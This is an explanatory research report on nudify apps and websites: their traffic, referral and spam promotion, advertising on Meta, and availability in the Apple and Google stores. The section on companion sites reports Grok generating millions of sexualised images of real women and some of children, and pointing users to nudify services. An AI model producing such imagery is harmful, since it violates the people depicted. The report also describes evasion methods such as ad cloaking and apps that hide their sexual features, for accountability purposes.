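# Nudify apps and websites: traffic, advertising, payments and app stores

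## What nudify services are and how many people visit them

Nudify services are commercial websites, apps and chat bots that use artificial intelligence (AI) to turn an ordinary photo of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image without that person's consent. Researchers call these images and videos synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery, or synthetic NCII. The people in them are overwhelmingly women and girls, and the users include teenagers. Indicator (2025), a subscription publication on digital deception, reports that in 2023 girls in Australia, Brazil, Italy, South Korea and several other countries began to discover that male classmates had made fake nudes from their photos.

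An app called DeepNude appeared in June 2019, and its creator withdrew it the day after a press article about it, according to *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025). People could also order custom intimate deepfakes on niche internet forums. The business then moved to automated websites, which operated at scale with adverts, referral rewards and online checkout, according to *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a report for the network-analysis company Graphika.

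Those websites mostly sell convenience. The pictures come from diffusion models, programs that learn from very large collections of captioned images how to generate a new picture or repaint part of an existing one. Several developers have released such models for anyone to download, but running one takes time, a capable computer and some patience with software. A nudify service runs the model, so the customer only has to upload a photo. The first few images are usually free, and after that the customer buys prepaid credits. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a later Graphika report (Patane, 2026), found that sites called these credits coins, tokens, gems and, in one case, "desires". Lakatos noted that a newcomer could often get a free image within minutes of arriving. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video and reach users* reported that by 2025 a growing number of services also offered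 short explicit videos made from a single photo.

### Companion sites, general tools and Grok

AI-companion sites and AI pornography generators are closely related to nudify services. Companion sites let customers chat with an invented character, while pornography generators typically create images from a description. Both can produce sexual images, but the person shown need not exist, so Patane treated them as separate businesses from nudify services. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and online harm, also left them out of its survey of 181 sites, *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). But ISD acknowledged that some pornography generators accept photos of real people, so its count omits some synthetic NCII.

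General image tools are harder to classify. A face-swapper, a photo editor or an app that shows a shopper in a different dress has legitimate uses, but will also produce synthetic NCII if its maker has not built in safeguards. Patane counted a service only if it openly advertised synthetic NCII or if there was high confidence that it offered it. ISD also included general tools if a manual review confirmed that the site could generate sexualised images. Neither tested the tools. ISD's analysts relied on operators' claims and would not upload even a picture with no human in it, because the upload might help to train the model. The difference in scope matters for the totals below, because many visitors to a popular face-swap site may have come for something harmless.

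Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI has built into the social network X, is a general-purpose tool that people used to undress women in photos. Users replied to women's photos asking Grok to undress them or change their clothes, and Grok answered publicly on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sampled the output after X introduced a one-click editing feature. CCDH's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, or about 190 a minute, including some 23,000 of children. xAI restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards against undressing edits on 14 January. ISD found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to alter a woman's clothing or appearance. Most dated from the two weeks or so before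 11 January, but users still posted over 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, when Grok seemed to have stopped complying.

These figures don't show whether Grok produced more images than the nudify services, because CCDH counted images, while the researchers who track nudify sites count visits or visitors. Patane saw Grok name nudify services and link to them in public replies on X when users asked which app had made an altered picture or which was best at making them. But when ISD asked Grok and five other chatbots for a list of nudify apps, all six refused.

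### Graphika's count of 2023

Lakatos identified 34 providers of synthetic NCII. Similarweb, a company that sells web traffic estimates, put the total number of unique visitors to their websites at over 24 million in September 2023. Lakatos also found 52 groups on the messaging app Telegram through which people reached such services, with at least 1 million users in total. Posts containing the services' referral links had increased steeply since 2022, Lakatos found.

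Lakatos attributed the growth of the business to open diffusion models, which had become good enough and easy enough to obtain that many more providers could make photorealistic fakes cheaply and in bulk. Indicator gives much the same account of 2023, when general-purpose models made it possible to create a fake with just one photo and an internet connection. The explanation is plausible and the timing fits, but Lakatos offered it as an assessment and did not test it. The services were also promoting themselves far more heavily over the same months, and a single month of traffic data cannot show how much of the growth came from cheaper production and how much from promotion.

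Murphy (2023), in *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*, a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried, wrote that "24 million people" had visited the sites, but the figure counts devices. Similarweb's *Understand Absolute Reach with Deduplicated Traffic Data* makes clear that its unique visitors are devices. Similarweb's *Unique Visitors* explains that the company adds desktop and mobile visitors together. A device counts once a month on each site, however often it returns. Graphika added up the counts for 34 sites, so someone who tried five of them, each on both a phone and a laptop, could enter the total ten times.

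Similarweb's *Total Visits* defines a visit as a session that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity or at midnight. A person who opens the same site on the same phone every evening for a week makes seven visits but counts as one unique visitor.

### Later counts, and why they do not add up to a growth rate

Lakatos returned to the subject in July 2025 with the staff of Indicator, reviewing 85 nudify sites by hand and drawing data about them from several outside platforms. The sites had about 18.5 million visitors a month. That October, Puglielli and Craanen published a smaller survey for ISD. They started from tools that ISD already knew and used Similarweb's "similar sites" function to find others with the same audiences, keywords and referrals, which led them to 31 sites. The smallest had 375 visits in May 2025 and the largest almost 4 million. They use both "unique visits" and "monthly visits",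 but seem to mean the second.

Indicator's update at the end of 2025 covered ten of the top sites it tracks. ISD's 2026 survey is by far the largest. Its analysts searched Google, Bing and Yahoo, followed the links they found, and added sites shared on social media.

| Count | Sites | Period | Unit | Monthly total | Average per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakatos, for Graphika | 34 | September 2023 | unique visitors | over 24 million | 0.71 million |
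| Puglielli and Craanen, for ISD | 31 | May 2025 | visits | 20.7 million | 0.67 million |
| Lakatos, for Indicator | 85 | published July 2025 | visitors | 18.5 million | 0.22 million |
| Indicator | 10 | October 2025 | visits | over 10 million | 1.0 million |
| ISD | 181 | December 2025 to March 2026 | unique visitors | 40.1 million | 0.22 million |

The difference between Graphika's audience figure of 24 million and ISD's 40.1 million, about two and a half years later, largely reflects ISD's longer list of sites. A longer search finds more sites, and most of the additional ones are small, so the total rises while the average falls. ISD's total is two thirds higher than Graphika's, but its average per site is more than two thirds lower, at 0.22 million compared with about 0.7 million. Neither average represents a typical site. One site in ISD's survey had over 9 million unique visitors a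 month, more than a fifth of the total, and Similarweb had no data for 21 of the 181 sites.

The choice of sites can affect traffic estimates more than any other factor. Indicator's ten sites had a little over 10 million visits in October 2025. ISD's ten busiest had 161 million from December 2025 to February 2026, or about 54 million a month. This fivefold difference is probably because the two lists contain different sites and ISD's broader definition includes some very large ones. The leading sites are unlikely to have grown that much in a matter of weeks. Those 54 million monthly visits to ten sites also exceed the 40.1 million unique visitors to all 181, so plotting visits and unique visitors on one graph would be misleading.

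Only Indicator tracked the same ten sites over time, and it found that their traffic rose 4% in six months. The main domain of one service often named in the press had 1.98 million visits in October, more than double its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. That gain of about a million visits is larger than the rise for the whole group, so the other nine together probably lost traffic. Even this comparison could be misleading, because operators run several domains at once and customers can move between them.

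All these figures also depend on modelling. Similarweb does not have access to a site's own logs unless the owner shares them. According to *No Easy Way Out* (2023), a study of attempts to force an extremist forum offline, it combines data from internet providers, browser plug-ins, web crawls and its own analytics services, and extrapolates to the whole internet. The study's researchers collected more than 19 million traffic records to check Similarweb's reliability and found that its data correlated closely with activity on the forum, which gives some support for using it on sites that advertisers avoid.

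The amount of traffic to nudify sites is less certain than whether it is rising or falling. *Measuring user interactions with websites* (Jansen, Jung and colleagues, 2022) compared a year of Similarweb and Google Analytics data for 86 ordinary websites. Google Analytics measures traffic through code on the site itself. Similarweb's averages were 19.4% lower for visits and 38.7% lower for unique visitors, although the two services ranked the sites in much the same order. If nudify sites behaved like those 86, the published totals would be too low. But Google Analytics counts cookies, which can overstate the number of visitors, and the paper cites other comparisons in which Similarweb's figures were too high, including an industry report where they were nearly 90% too high for small sites. ISD treats its own traffic figures as a guide to scale and proportion. On that reading, nudify sites have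 a monthly audience in the tens of millions, but the number of individual people is unknown because someone who uses several devices or visits several sites is counted more than once.

### Where the visits come from

For the ten busiest sites ISD broke the 161 million visits down by source.

| Source | Visits | Share | What falls under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84.5 million | 52.5% | typed addresses, bookmarks, links that carry no record of their origin |
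| Organic search | 40.3 million | 25.0% | unpaid search results |
| Referrals | 26.0 million | 16.1% | links on other websites |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% | links on social platforms |
| Display ads | 4.4 million | 2.7% | banners and similar adverts on other sites |
| Email and paid search | about 12,000 | under 0.01% | links in web-based email, search adverts |

Many of the visitors counted as "direct" may be customers who already know the address. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* observed that the most popular services seem to have a steady stream of repeat customers, and that they often find new ones through adult websites and content creators, which would also fit the referral share. But "direct" also includes visits whose source is unknown. When someone clicks a link on a web page, the browser normally sends the next site a record of where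 the click came from. Links in separate programs, such as mail and messaging apps, often send no such record, and Similarweb's *Marketing Channels* lists messaging apps as an example of a source counted as "direct". The category can therefore include both a boy who taps a link a friend sent him in a chat and a paying customer on a tenth visit.

ISD found that most social-media visits to nudify sites came from mainstream platforms, whereas earlier research had stressed Telegram, Discord and 4chan. It counted 1.82 million visits from YouTube, 1.3 million from X, 691,000 from Reddit and 464,000 from Facebook, compared with 248,000 from Telegram and 47,000 from Discord. The YouTube and X figures are good evidence that those platforms send people to nudify sites, but the low Telegram and Discord figures are weak evidence that messaging apps send few, because visits from links in those apps are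 the most likely to be recorded without their source. ISD also warns that its monitoring of posts could not reach private groups or encrypted chats.

The advertising share is also uncertain. Patane found Facebook adverts that led to an intermediate page before the service, and a visit by that route may not be recorded as coming from an advert. Similarweb has since made affiliate links, which earn the person who posts them a share of the revenue, a separate category. It made this change in April 2026 and recalculated 37 months of history, so the same ten sites could now show a different split.

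About 3.1 million of the 161 million visits seemed to come from the United Kingdom, though a virtual private network can disguise a visitor's country. The traffic data do not include visitors' ages. Of the 163 sites in ISD's survey that opened from the UK on 1 April 2026, two had a real age check, 61 had only a button for visitors to confirm they were 18, and 100 had neither.

### Telegram bots and phone apps

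Many customers don't need a website because they can use a Telegram bot, an automated account that receives a photo in a chat and sends back an altered version. Similarweb estimates traffic to web addresses, so its figures exclude these exchanges. In March 2026 ISD gathered 901 Telegram links from social-media posts and chats, and judged 148 of the channels, groups and bots behind them to be relevant. At least 36 were bots that made synthetic NCII. Two of the channels sharing the images had about 74,000 members each.

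Telegram membership figures cannot fill the gap in the visitor counts. The 1 million Telegram users Lakatos counted had joined the 52 groups at any time up to September 2023, while the 24 million unique visitors all came in that month. The same person could also belong to several groups and use several sites. Lists of bots go out of date quickly. Wired's 2024 investigation, which ISD cites, found that Telegram appeared to remove nudify bots only after journalists pointed them out, and that new ones soon replaced them.

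The same operator often runs both a nudify website and a Telegram bot. An automated scan of ISD's 181 sites found references to Telegram on only 15, but when analysts checked 28 of the busier sites by hand, a clear majority had a Telegram channel, bot or affiliate group. Web traffic figures stop counting customers who move from the website to the bot, even though they are still using, and perhaps paying, the same operator.

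Similarweb's breakdown by source also excludes phone apps, because it covers only web traffic. App use is usually measured by downloads, which show that someone installed an app but not whether they ever opened it again. Neither measure counts people who run an open model on their own computer.

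## How the services advertise: referral links, spam and paid ads

Nudify services get much of their publicity from customers and outside marketers. A customer who opens an account receives a referral link containing a personal code. When someone follows the link, the site adds credits to the customer's account, which gives a teenager who has run out of free images a reason to bring in friends. Lakatos found a reward of this kind at every service in Graphika's 2023 survey. Affiliate programmes use similar links but pay partners a share of what their visitors spend, so marketers with no interest in the images can earn money by advertising the site.

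Both arrangements encourage spam. Lakatos wrote that someone who asked under a news story where to find the app might receive a barrage of replies linking to nudify sites and chat groups. Many of the accounts posting the links looked automated, but some seemed to belong to real users. Administrators of the services coached their users on how to get such comments seen.

Lakatos measured the spam with data from Meltwater, a media-monitoring company, counting posts and comments on Reddit and X that contained referral links to the surveyed services. The count rose from 1,280 in 2022 to over 32,100 in 2023 up to September, an increase of 2,408%. If the 2022 count covers the whole year, the monthly average rose even more, from about 107 to about 3,570, or 33-fold. But Lakatos chose services that were active in 2023. Some may not have existed a year earlier, and the 2022 count omits links to services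 that closed before the survey, so part of the rise may come from new services replacing old ones.

Affiliates' earnings are harder to establish. One prominent service claims that its programme has generated $2.6 million in affiliate profits, but Patane could not verify this from public information. The operator has a reason to exaggerate because it wants to recruit more affiliates.

### Spam on X and in search results

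Patane examined a network of about 45,000 X accounts, very likely automated or fake, that promoted one prominent nudify service. The accounts posted more than 74,000 times between April 2025 and the end of February 2026, using 16 templates that all called a new AI tool astonishing and linked to the site. Each account posted fewer than two times on average, so suspending any one would have removed very little. Indicator and ISD had both described the network in 2025, and it was still posting months later.

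Few people seem to have responded to the posts. Patane looked at the ten accounts that posted most in the last week of February and found that they had almost no followers and their posts had little or no engagement. The 1.3 million visits that ISD traced to X could have come from other posts or from the service's own X account, which has about 90,000 followers. Some people may also have searched X for the hashtags and followed a link without liking or replying to anything.

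Other spammers targeted search engines, which bring the biggest nudify sites far more visits than social media does. Between August and October 2025, Patane found Google results that led to PDF files promoting nudify services and AI-companion sites. Spammers had planted the files on dozens of university and government websites, including those of Harvard Business School, the University of Wollongong in Australia, and state agencies in California and New York. They very likely chose these websites because search engines tend to treat such sites as trustworthy.

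Patane also found 54 public chats on Blackbox.ai, an AI platform, in which users had asked for promotional articles designed to rank well on Google. Of these, 22 promoted the same service as the X network. Some of the requests were for articles about "teen safety", but the finished articles still linked to the service. On YouTube, 25 channels had published videos offering discount codes for nudify services or explaining how to install modified apps.

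Patane thinks affiliates were probably behind the PDFs and the chats, but could not tell who ran the YouTube channels. If affiliates do much of this advertising, closing a service's own social-media accounts will not stop it, because the affiliates will still earn commission.

### CrushAI and Meta's response

Most of the research on paid ads concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. This is partly because Meta runs a public, searchable library of ads on its platforms, and European Union (EU) law requires large platforms to name whoever paid for an ad shown in the EU. Patane also found accounts or ads promoting nudify services on Pinterest, Reddit, TikTok and several other platforms, so researchers' focus on Meta does not prove that it carries most of the advertising.

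The best-documented advertiser is CrushAI, a group of nudify sites and apps. Indicator reported that over about a year, its operators used dozens of web addresses, hundreds of advertiser accounts and thousands of ads to get past Meta's checks. In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind CrushAI, in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising on Meta's platforms. In its complaint, Meta counted more than 87,000 ads that broke its rules, according to a news report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The ads ran on at least 135 Facebook pages, according to The Next Web's *Facebook and Instagram ran nudify-app ads from a single Chinese firm* (2026). On the day Meta announced the lawsuit, Indicator still found 13 active CrushAI ads and over 100 for other nudify services, which Meta then removed.

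The lawsuit has no known outcome. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published nine months later, says only that the company had sued, and neither side seems to have announced a judgment or settlement since.

Meta described its other measures in *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025). It built technology to recognise ads for nudify services even when they contained no nudity, and to find copies of ads it had already removed. It also began sending the web addresses of nudify services to other technology companies through Lantern, an industry programme for sharing warnings about child safety. Meta had shared more than 3,800 addresses by June 2025 and more than 5,500 by March 2026. It therefore shared most of them in about the first ten weeks, perhaps because it began with a backlog.

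That September, Meta sent legal warnings to 46 more companies and removed over 5,000 ads and 96 advertiser accounts linked to them, according to AdNews' *Meta blocks Nudify apps* (2025). Six investigations during 2025 led Meta to act against 771 Facebook users and 230 pages.

Meta says some ads still get through because advertisers keep changing their methods, and Patane's findings support this. Between August 2025 and March 2026, Patane identified four networks of Facebook pages that ran ads for nudify services. Most of the pages had a person's name and hardly any posts, and the ads hinted at what the service did without stating it. One network advertised four different services, which suggests it was working for hire.

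Some of the web addresses in the ads also contained code for cloaking, which shows a harmless page to automated checkers and sends human visitors to the real one. A review system that looks only at the ad and the page it receives could therefore approve both.

### What the audits of Meta's ads found

To check whether the new measures were working, Indicator and the American Sunlight Project, a research group, counted ads for 15 nudify services in roughly the three months after Meta's announcement. They found 4,215. Meta had deleted many of them before the researchers got in touch, but 163 were still running. Meta then removed hundreds more, along with at least 20 pages and accounts. By that time, the operator of one blocked website had placed another 330 ads through other accounts.

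Those 4,215 ads reached 359,547 users in the EU and the UK, where Meta publishes such figures. Indicator scaled this up by population and estimated that the ads reached over a million users worldwide. The estimate is rough because it assumes that advertisers spread their ads evenly around the world. Some advertisers had registered under names such as "ddd" and "111", which defeats the purpose of the EU's disclosure rule.

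Later that month, Indicator reported finding over 1,000 ads for nudify services in another search, and Meta again removed the ads and disabled the accounts. Indicator put the 2025 total at more than 25,000 ads. Some of the newest ads led to services that did not deliver the promised images, so scammers seem to have entered the market.

Indicator's next large audit, in September 2026, found 11,336 ads since February. Meta had eventually removed 85.7% of them and taken no action on 1,616. More than half, 5,909, promoted web addresses or came from publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta. These ads are stronger evidence of weak enforcement than the total, because Meta could have identified them from the earlier reports. Meta replied that criminals were adapting their tactics to evade moderation, and that it would review the ads.

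The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a research group that campaigns for more accountability from large technology companies, investigated the advertising agency GatherOne in *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads*, published in July 2026. GatherOne is one of eleven Meta-approved agencies that Chinese companies normally use to advertise on Facebook and Instagram, because China blocks both platforms. TTP searched the EU disclosures for ads that listed GatherOne as the payer and found 210 Facebook pages that had run 30,800 ads for face-swap and other AI apps. It then downloaded the apps that were still available, tried their free features and confirmed that some of them could make synthetic NCII. Of the 210 pages, 43 had run more than 7,600 ads for those apps.

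Meta had removed ads from 179 of the 210 pages for breaking its rules, but at least two dozen pages kept advertising afterwards. One page ran another 340 ads after Meta removed one under its child sexual exploitation policy.

Meta did not answer TTP's questions. It told Bloomberg that it takes "aggressive steps" against nudify apps and that advertisers who break its rules risk cancelled ads, fines and the loss of their accounts (Purnell, 2026, *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says*). GatherOne said that it followed Meta's policies, did not tolerate such material and had stopped opening advertising accounts for nudify and face-swap services.

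TTP's director, Katie Paul, argues that Meta could block these ads before they run but would lose revenue if it did. Meta's revenue from China was $18.4 billion in 2024. Reuters reported that, according to internal Meta documents, about 19% of that revenue came from ads for scams, pornography and other banned content. Meta disputed the report's accuracy. Neither figure separates out revenue from nudify ads. The audits show that Meta kept accepting ads from pages it had already caught, but they can't establish the reason.

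In September 2026, TTP's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) reported over 300 ads from that year that contained child sexual abuse imagery. Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) gives the exact number as 332. In most of the ads, the advertiser had used AI to alter a photo of a child so that the child appeared to perform a sex act. TTP traced several of the photos to real children, including a member of a European royal family. Most of the ads promoted AI apps from China, and TTP confirmed that many of these apps could make synthetic NCII. Several of the ads had come through Chinese agencies approved by Meta.

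Within hours of hearing from TTP, Meta removed about 150 ads that were still visible in its ad library. It also reclassified more than 100 ads it had taken down earlier, from adult content violations to child exploitation. Any earlier count of child exploitation ads based on those records would have been too low. TTP found dozens more similar ads in the following days.

The OECD's *Meta Platforms Ran Hundreds of AI-Generated Child Abuse Ads* (2026), an AI-written incident summary, gives the ads' worldwide reach as over 29,000 users. But Meta did not answer TTP's question about this, so the figure may cover only the countries where Meta publishes reach data.

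### Why the counts cannot be added together

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator and the American Sunlight Project | June to September 2025 | ads for 15 nudify services | 4,215 |
| Indicator | all of 2025 | ads for nudify services | over 25,000 |
| Indicator | 4 December 2025 to early 2026 | ads for 13 websites and 6 apps | 4,431 |
| Indicator | February to September 2026 | ads for nudify websites | 11,336 |
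| TTP | found April to June 2026 | GatherOne ads for apps that TTP tested | over 7,600 |
| TTP | January to September 2026 | ads with child sexual abuse imagery | over 300 |
| Meta | November 2025 to January 2026 | ads removed for trying to promote nudify apps | over 344,000 |

Several of these counts overlap. Indicator's total for 2025 covers the months of its audit with the American Sunlight Project, as well as most of December. Its 2026 audit covers the same spring and summer as TTP's work on GatherOne, and at least 40 of the ads in that audit seemed to be GatherOne's, based on the advertisers' names. TTP's roughly 300 child abuse ads could also appear in either of the larger counts for 2026.

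The number of ads is also a poor guide to how many people saw them. ISD found more than 600 identical ads for nudify tools that Meta had shown to UK users between April and July 2025. Meta's ad library lists each copy as a separate ad, however many people it reached.

All the counts by outside researchers are minimums. They can find only ads whose wording, web address or advertiser they know to look for, and TTP could not test features that required payment or apps that had left the stores. Before June 2025, Indicator had identified a little over 10,000 nudify ads on Meta's platforms, while Meta counted 87,000 from CrushAI alone in its complaint.

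Meta's figure of 344,000 removals in three months is many times larger than the number of ads found in any of the audits. The company describes them as ads that "attempted to promote" nudify apps and does not say how many of them users saw before removal. Either Meta blocked most of them before they ran and the audits counted the small share that got through, or most of them ran and the audits missed nearly all of them.

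### Would removing the ads reduce use?

The traffic data suggest that it would make little difference to the largest websites. The ten busiest sites in ISD's survey got only about one in 16 of their visits from display ads and social media combined, and roughly 0.5 per cent from Facebook and Instagram.

Chad Steel, a digital forensics researcher at George Mason University, is also doubtful. Steel told Purnell that action by social networks and app stores may have only a limited effect, because many teenagers already know how to reach these services directly or through messaging apps. This is an expert judgement, and Steel's own survey did not report how teenagers had found the tools. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 in January 2025. It found that 55.3% had made at least one image with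 a nudification tool, often of themselves, and 36.3% reported that someone had made an image of them without their consent.

These percentages may be too high for American teenagers in general. The participants came from a commercial survey panel, and only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form agreed to let their child take part. Steel acknowledges that the children of parents who refused may behave differently. A survey by Thorn, a child-safety charity, found that one in 17 people aged 13 to 20 had been victims of fake explicit images, according to FOX 13's *AI deepfake pornography targeting teens is rising, new survey warns*. That is about 6%, a sixth of Steel's figure, although the age groups differ and the questions may too. If fewer teenagers have used these tools than Steel's sample suggests, more of them could first learn about the tools from an ad. Steel also found that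 most of those who had tried the tools were experimenting, not using them regularly. Occasional users may depend more on an ad or a friend's link than regular customers do.

ISD's traffic figures also miss much of the effect of ads. They cover the ten busiest sites, but Indicator found that the services buying ads on Meta are mostly smaller, with tens of thousands of visits or downloads. Ads could account for a large share of the traffic to a site of that size. Someone who first arrives through an ad may also bookmark the site and return ten times, which Similarweb would record as one visit from the ad and ten direct visits. CrushAI's operators kept buying ads after Meta had repeatedly removed them, so the ads very likely brought in paying customers.

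Removing ads would therefore probably hurt smaller services most, and would reduce the number of first-time users more than the number of regular customers. The effect on phone apps, which the traffic figures do not cover, could be larger. The research company AppMagic estimates that a handful of the apps in TTP's GatherOne study had over 2.5 million downloads combined, but Purnell notes that it is unclear how many came from the ads.

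## Nudify apps in the Apple and Google stores

Apple and Google both ban nudify apps from their stores, but Google's rules were more explicit until October 2026. Google Play prohibits apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a prank. It also prohibits sexual poses by people who are nude or "minimally clothed". Apple relied on a general rule against "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "just plain creepy".

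Researchers check whether the stores enforce these bans by searching a store, installing the apps that come up and trying them on AI-generated photos of people who do not exist. The results are better evidence of what a service can do than the surveys of nudify sites, which relied largely on operators' claims. But they don't show how often customers use an app to nudify photos.

### What TTP found in January and April

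TTP published *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* in January 2026, during the controversy over Grok. TTP searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and also tried apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had shared. It found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store that could show a clothed woman naked, partly naked or in a bikini. Both stores carried 38 of these, so there were 64 different apps. AppMagic estimated that the apps had 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million.

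TTP used only free features. If an app had none, TTP looked for templates on its home screen, which are ready-made effects for users' photos. The count therefore includes some apps that TTP judged by what they advertised and may leave out others whose sexual features required a subscription.

In April, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* examined the stores' search systems. TTP opened new accounts, entered seven search terms and tested the first ten apps for each term, including any ads. It found that 18 of the 46 apps from Apple's store and 20 of the 49 from Google Play could digitally undress a woman. AppMagic put their combined downloads at 483 million and their revenue at $122 million.

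Three of the Apple searches had an ad for a nudify app as the top result. Apple sells and places these ads itself. Two of the Google searches showed a row of sponsored apps, one of which invited users to upload a photo of "a real person" and have the clothes removed. The stores also suggested new searches as TTP typed. Apple's suggestions led to nine nudify apps and Google's to two.

### The October test with teenage accounts

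For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), TTP created two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old American boy. One account in each pair had parental controls that allowed only apps rated suitable for 13-year-olds. TTP tried 14 search terms and tested the first 15 apps for each. The four accounts had access to 135 apps that could make synthetic NCII, and both stores showed them ads for such apps.

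Parental controls reduced the number of apps the accounts could download but did not block them all. The restricted Apple account could still download 24 and the restricted Google account 51, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. TTP had also set these accounts to ask a parent to approve each download, but a parent who saw that an app was rated for 13-year-olds would have had little reason to refuse.

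The ratings depend on information that developers supply. Google told TTP in April that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on Google Play, but a rating can still be wrong if the developer has described the app inaccurately. In January TTP found a face-swap app rated for all ages on Google Play and for 17 and over in Apple's store. After TTP contacted developers in April, one raised its app's rating from 16 to 18 and another said it would change its app's rating from "Everyone" to 18.

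AppMagic's totals for the 135 apps are far larger than the earlier ones, at 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue.

| TTP study | Searches | Apps counted | Downloads | Revenue | Downloads per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | terms such as "nudify", plus CNBC's list | 55 on Google Play, 47 on Apple's store | 705 million | $117 million | 11 million |
| April 2026 | 7 terms, first 10 results | 20 on Google Play, 18 on Apple's store | 483 million | $122 million | about 13 million |
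| October 2026 | 14 terms, first 15 results | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | 41 million |

By October, Apple and Google had both blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake" in their stores. Most of the terms that still worked were general ones, such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator". Those searches return popular editing apps, which explains why the average number of downloads per app had roughly tripled since April. The nudify trade itself did not grow eightfold between January and October.

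The totals also cover every use of each app since its launch. Someone who buys a year's subscription to edit holiday photos adds to the $3.9 billion, even if they don't know the app can undress people. The earlier totals have the same weakness. Reface, a face-swap app that TTP identified in January, alone has over 100 million Android installs. The October figures count people who installed apps that can make synthetic NCII, and only a small fraction of them may have wanted the apps for that purpose.

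### When an editing app counts as a nudify app

In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, a working paper from Cornell and Georgetown universities, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested how many ordinary-looking apps have this capability. They searched both stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps. They could test only the 155 that let the user supply both the face and the body. Most of the others had no face-swap feature, offered only the developer's own pictures, were no longer in the store or did not work.

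The researchers tested each app with four pairs of AI-generated images, each showing a clothed person and a nude body. The pairs covered men and women with lighter and darker skin. Unlike TTP, the researchers paid when an app required it. Of the 155 apps, 109 (70%) made all four swaps and 30 rejected all four. The other 16 rejected only some, so they probably had a nudity filter that worked unevenly. Eight of these failed only on images of people with darker skin, and three only on images of people with lighter skin.

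Judged by what they can do, 70% of the apps that the researchers tested are nudify apps, but none of the 155 apps advertised the ability to nudify images in its store description.

The person in the picture suffers the same harm however the app was described, which is a good reason to define nudify apps by capability. But that definition would also cover many photo editors whose makers never considered this use. Face-swappers also require the user to find a nude picture first, unlike apps with a button for removing clothes. A definition based on marketing is easier to apply, but developers who want to stay in the stores have a reason not to mention nudity.

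It seems more useful to ask whether the developer has taken reasonable steps to prevent synthetic NCII. The EU was moving in this direction in May 2026. Daffalla and colleagues report that a provisional change to its AI Act would have banned both nudify apps and general AI apps without safeguards. The 109 apps that made every swap would fail such a test, but the 16 with unreliable filters would be harder to judge.

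Reface is one of those 16. TTP could not test it in April because it had no free features, but pointed to its templates of women in bikinis and on Playboy covers. Reface's lawyer replied that Google had investigated the app after the January report and found it complied with every policy. In the face-swap study, the app blocked three of the four nude swaps, but not the one with the man with darker skin. Few people would call Reface a nudify app on that evidence, but its filter needed work.

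The count also depends on how much clothing an app must be able to remove to be included. TTP's January total includes apps that could only produce bikini pictures, and by April two apps that had made nudes in January would only produce bikini pictures. TTP considers making such pictures a breach of Google's rules, but the developer of a companion app told TTP that swimwear "is not sexual content under any standard definition". A bikini picture of a classmate can still be humiliating, as the Grok episode showed, but a total that includes both kinds of app will overstate the number that make nudes.

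Developers may not know what their own apps can do. In TTP's April study, an app that used xAI's Grok to generate images produced a topless picture of a test figure, although Grok's own phone apps had refused similar requests. The Tokyo-based developer said he had not known that Grok could produce such images and that he had tightened the settings. Eric Zeng, who co-wrote the face-swap paper, told Indicator that the underlying AI models were not designed to prevent this use, and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions.

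Daffalla and colleagues found no significant link between an app's safety and its popularity, terms of service or advertised uses, so the stores can't easily identify unsafe apps from this information. They recommend that the stores regularly test a sample of image apps by hand. Their results may understate the problem because they left out video and live face-swaps. But they used a single search term, and some apps might treat real photos differently from AI-generated ones.

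### The network behind the pet portraits

Some developers hide their apps' sexual features. *Advertised by Design*, a report by Paul Bouchaud of the non-profit research group AI Forensics, describes a network of such apps, and Wired published its own investigation on 2 November 2026. Bouchaud examined an app on Google Play that appeared to be for trying out hairstyles and clothes. People who installed it in the usual way saw only those features, according to the Taiwanese news report *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026). People who came from one of the network's ads on Meta could instead see a web page inside the app that offered to make sexual images.

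Other apps in the network posed as pet-portrait makers, language tutors and workout coaches, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight*. Each app contacts a server that selects which interface to show. The researchers could not work out all the conditions for showing the nudify interface, but arriving from a sexually explicit Meta ad seemed to be one. Nudify ads use the same kind of cloaking, but here the harmless version is a working app, so a store employee who opened it would probably have found nothing wrong.

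Bouchaud used configuration data from related websites to link 444 app records. Of these, 27 were available on Google Play and 21 on Apple's store on 11 September 2026. The others may have been removed earlier or never published. If many were removed, the operators probably treated individual apps as disposable and replaced them as the stores took them down.

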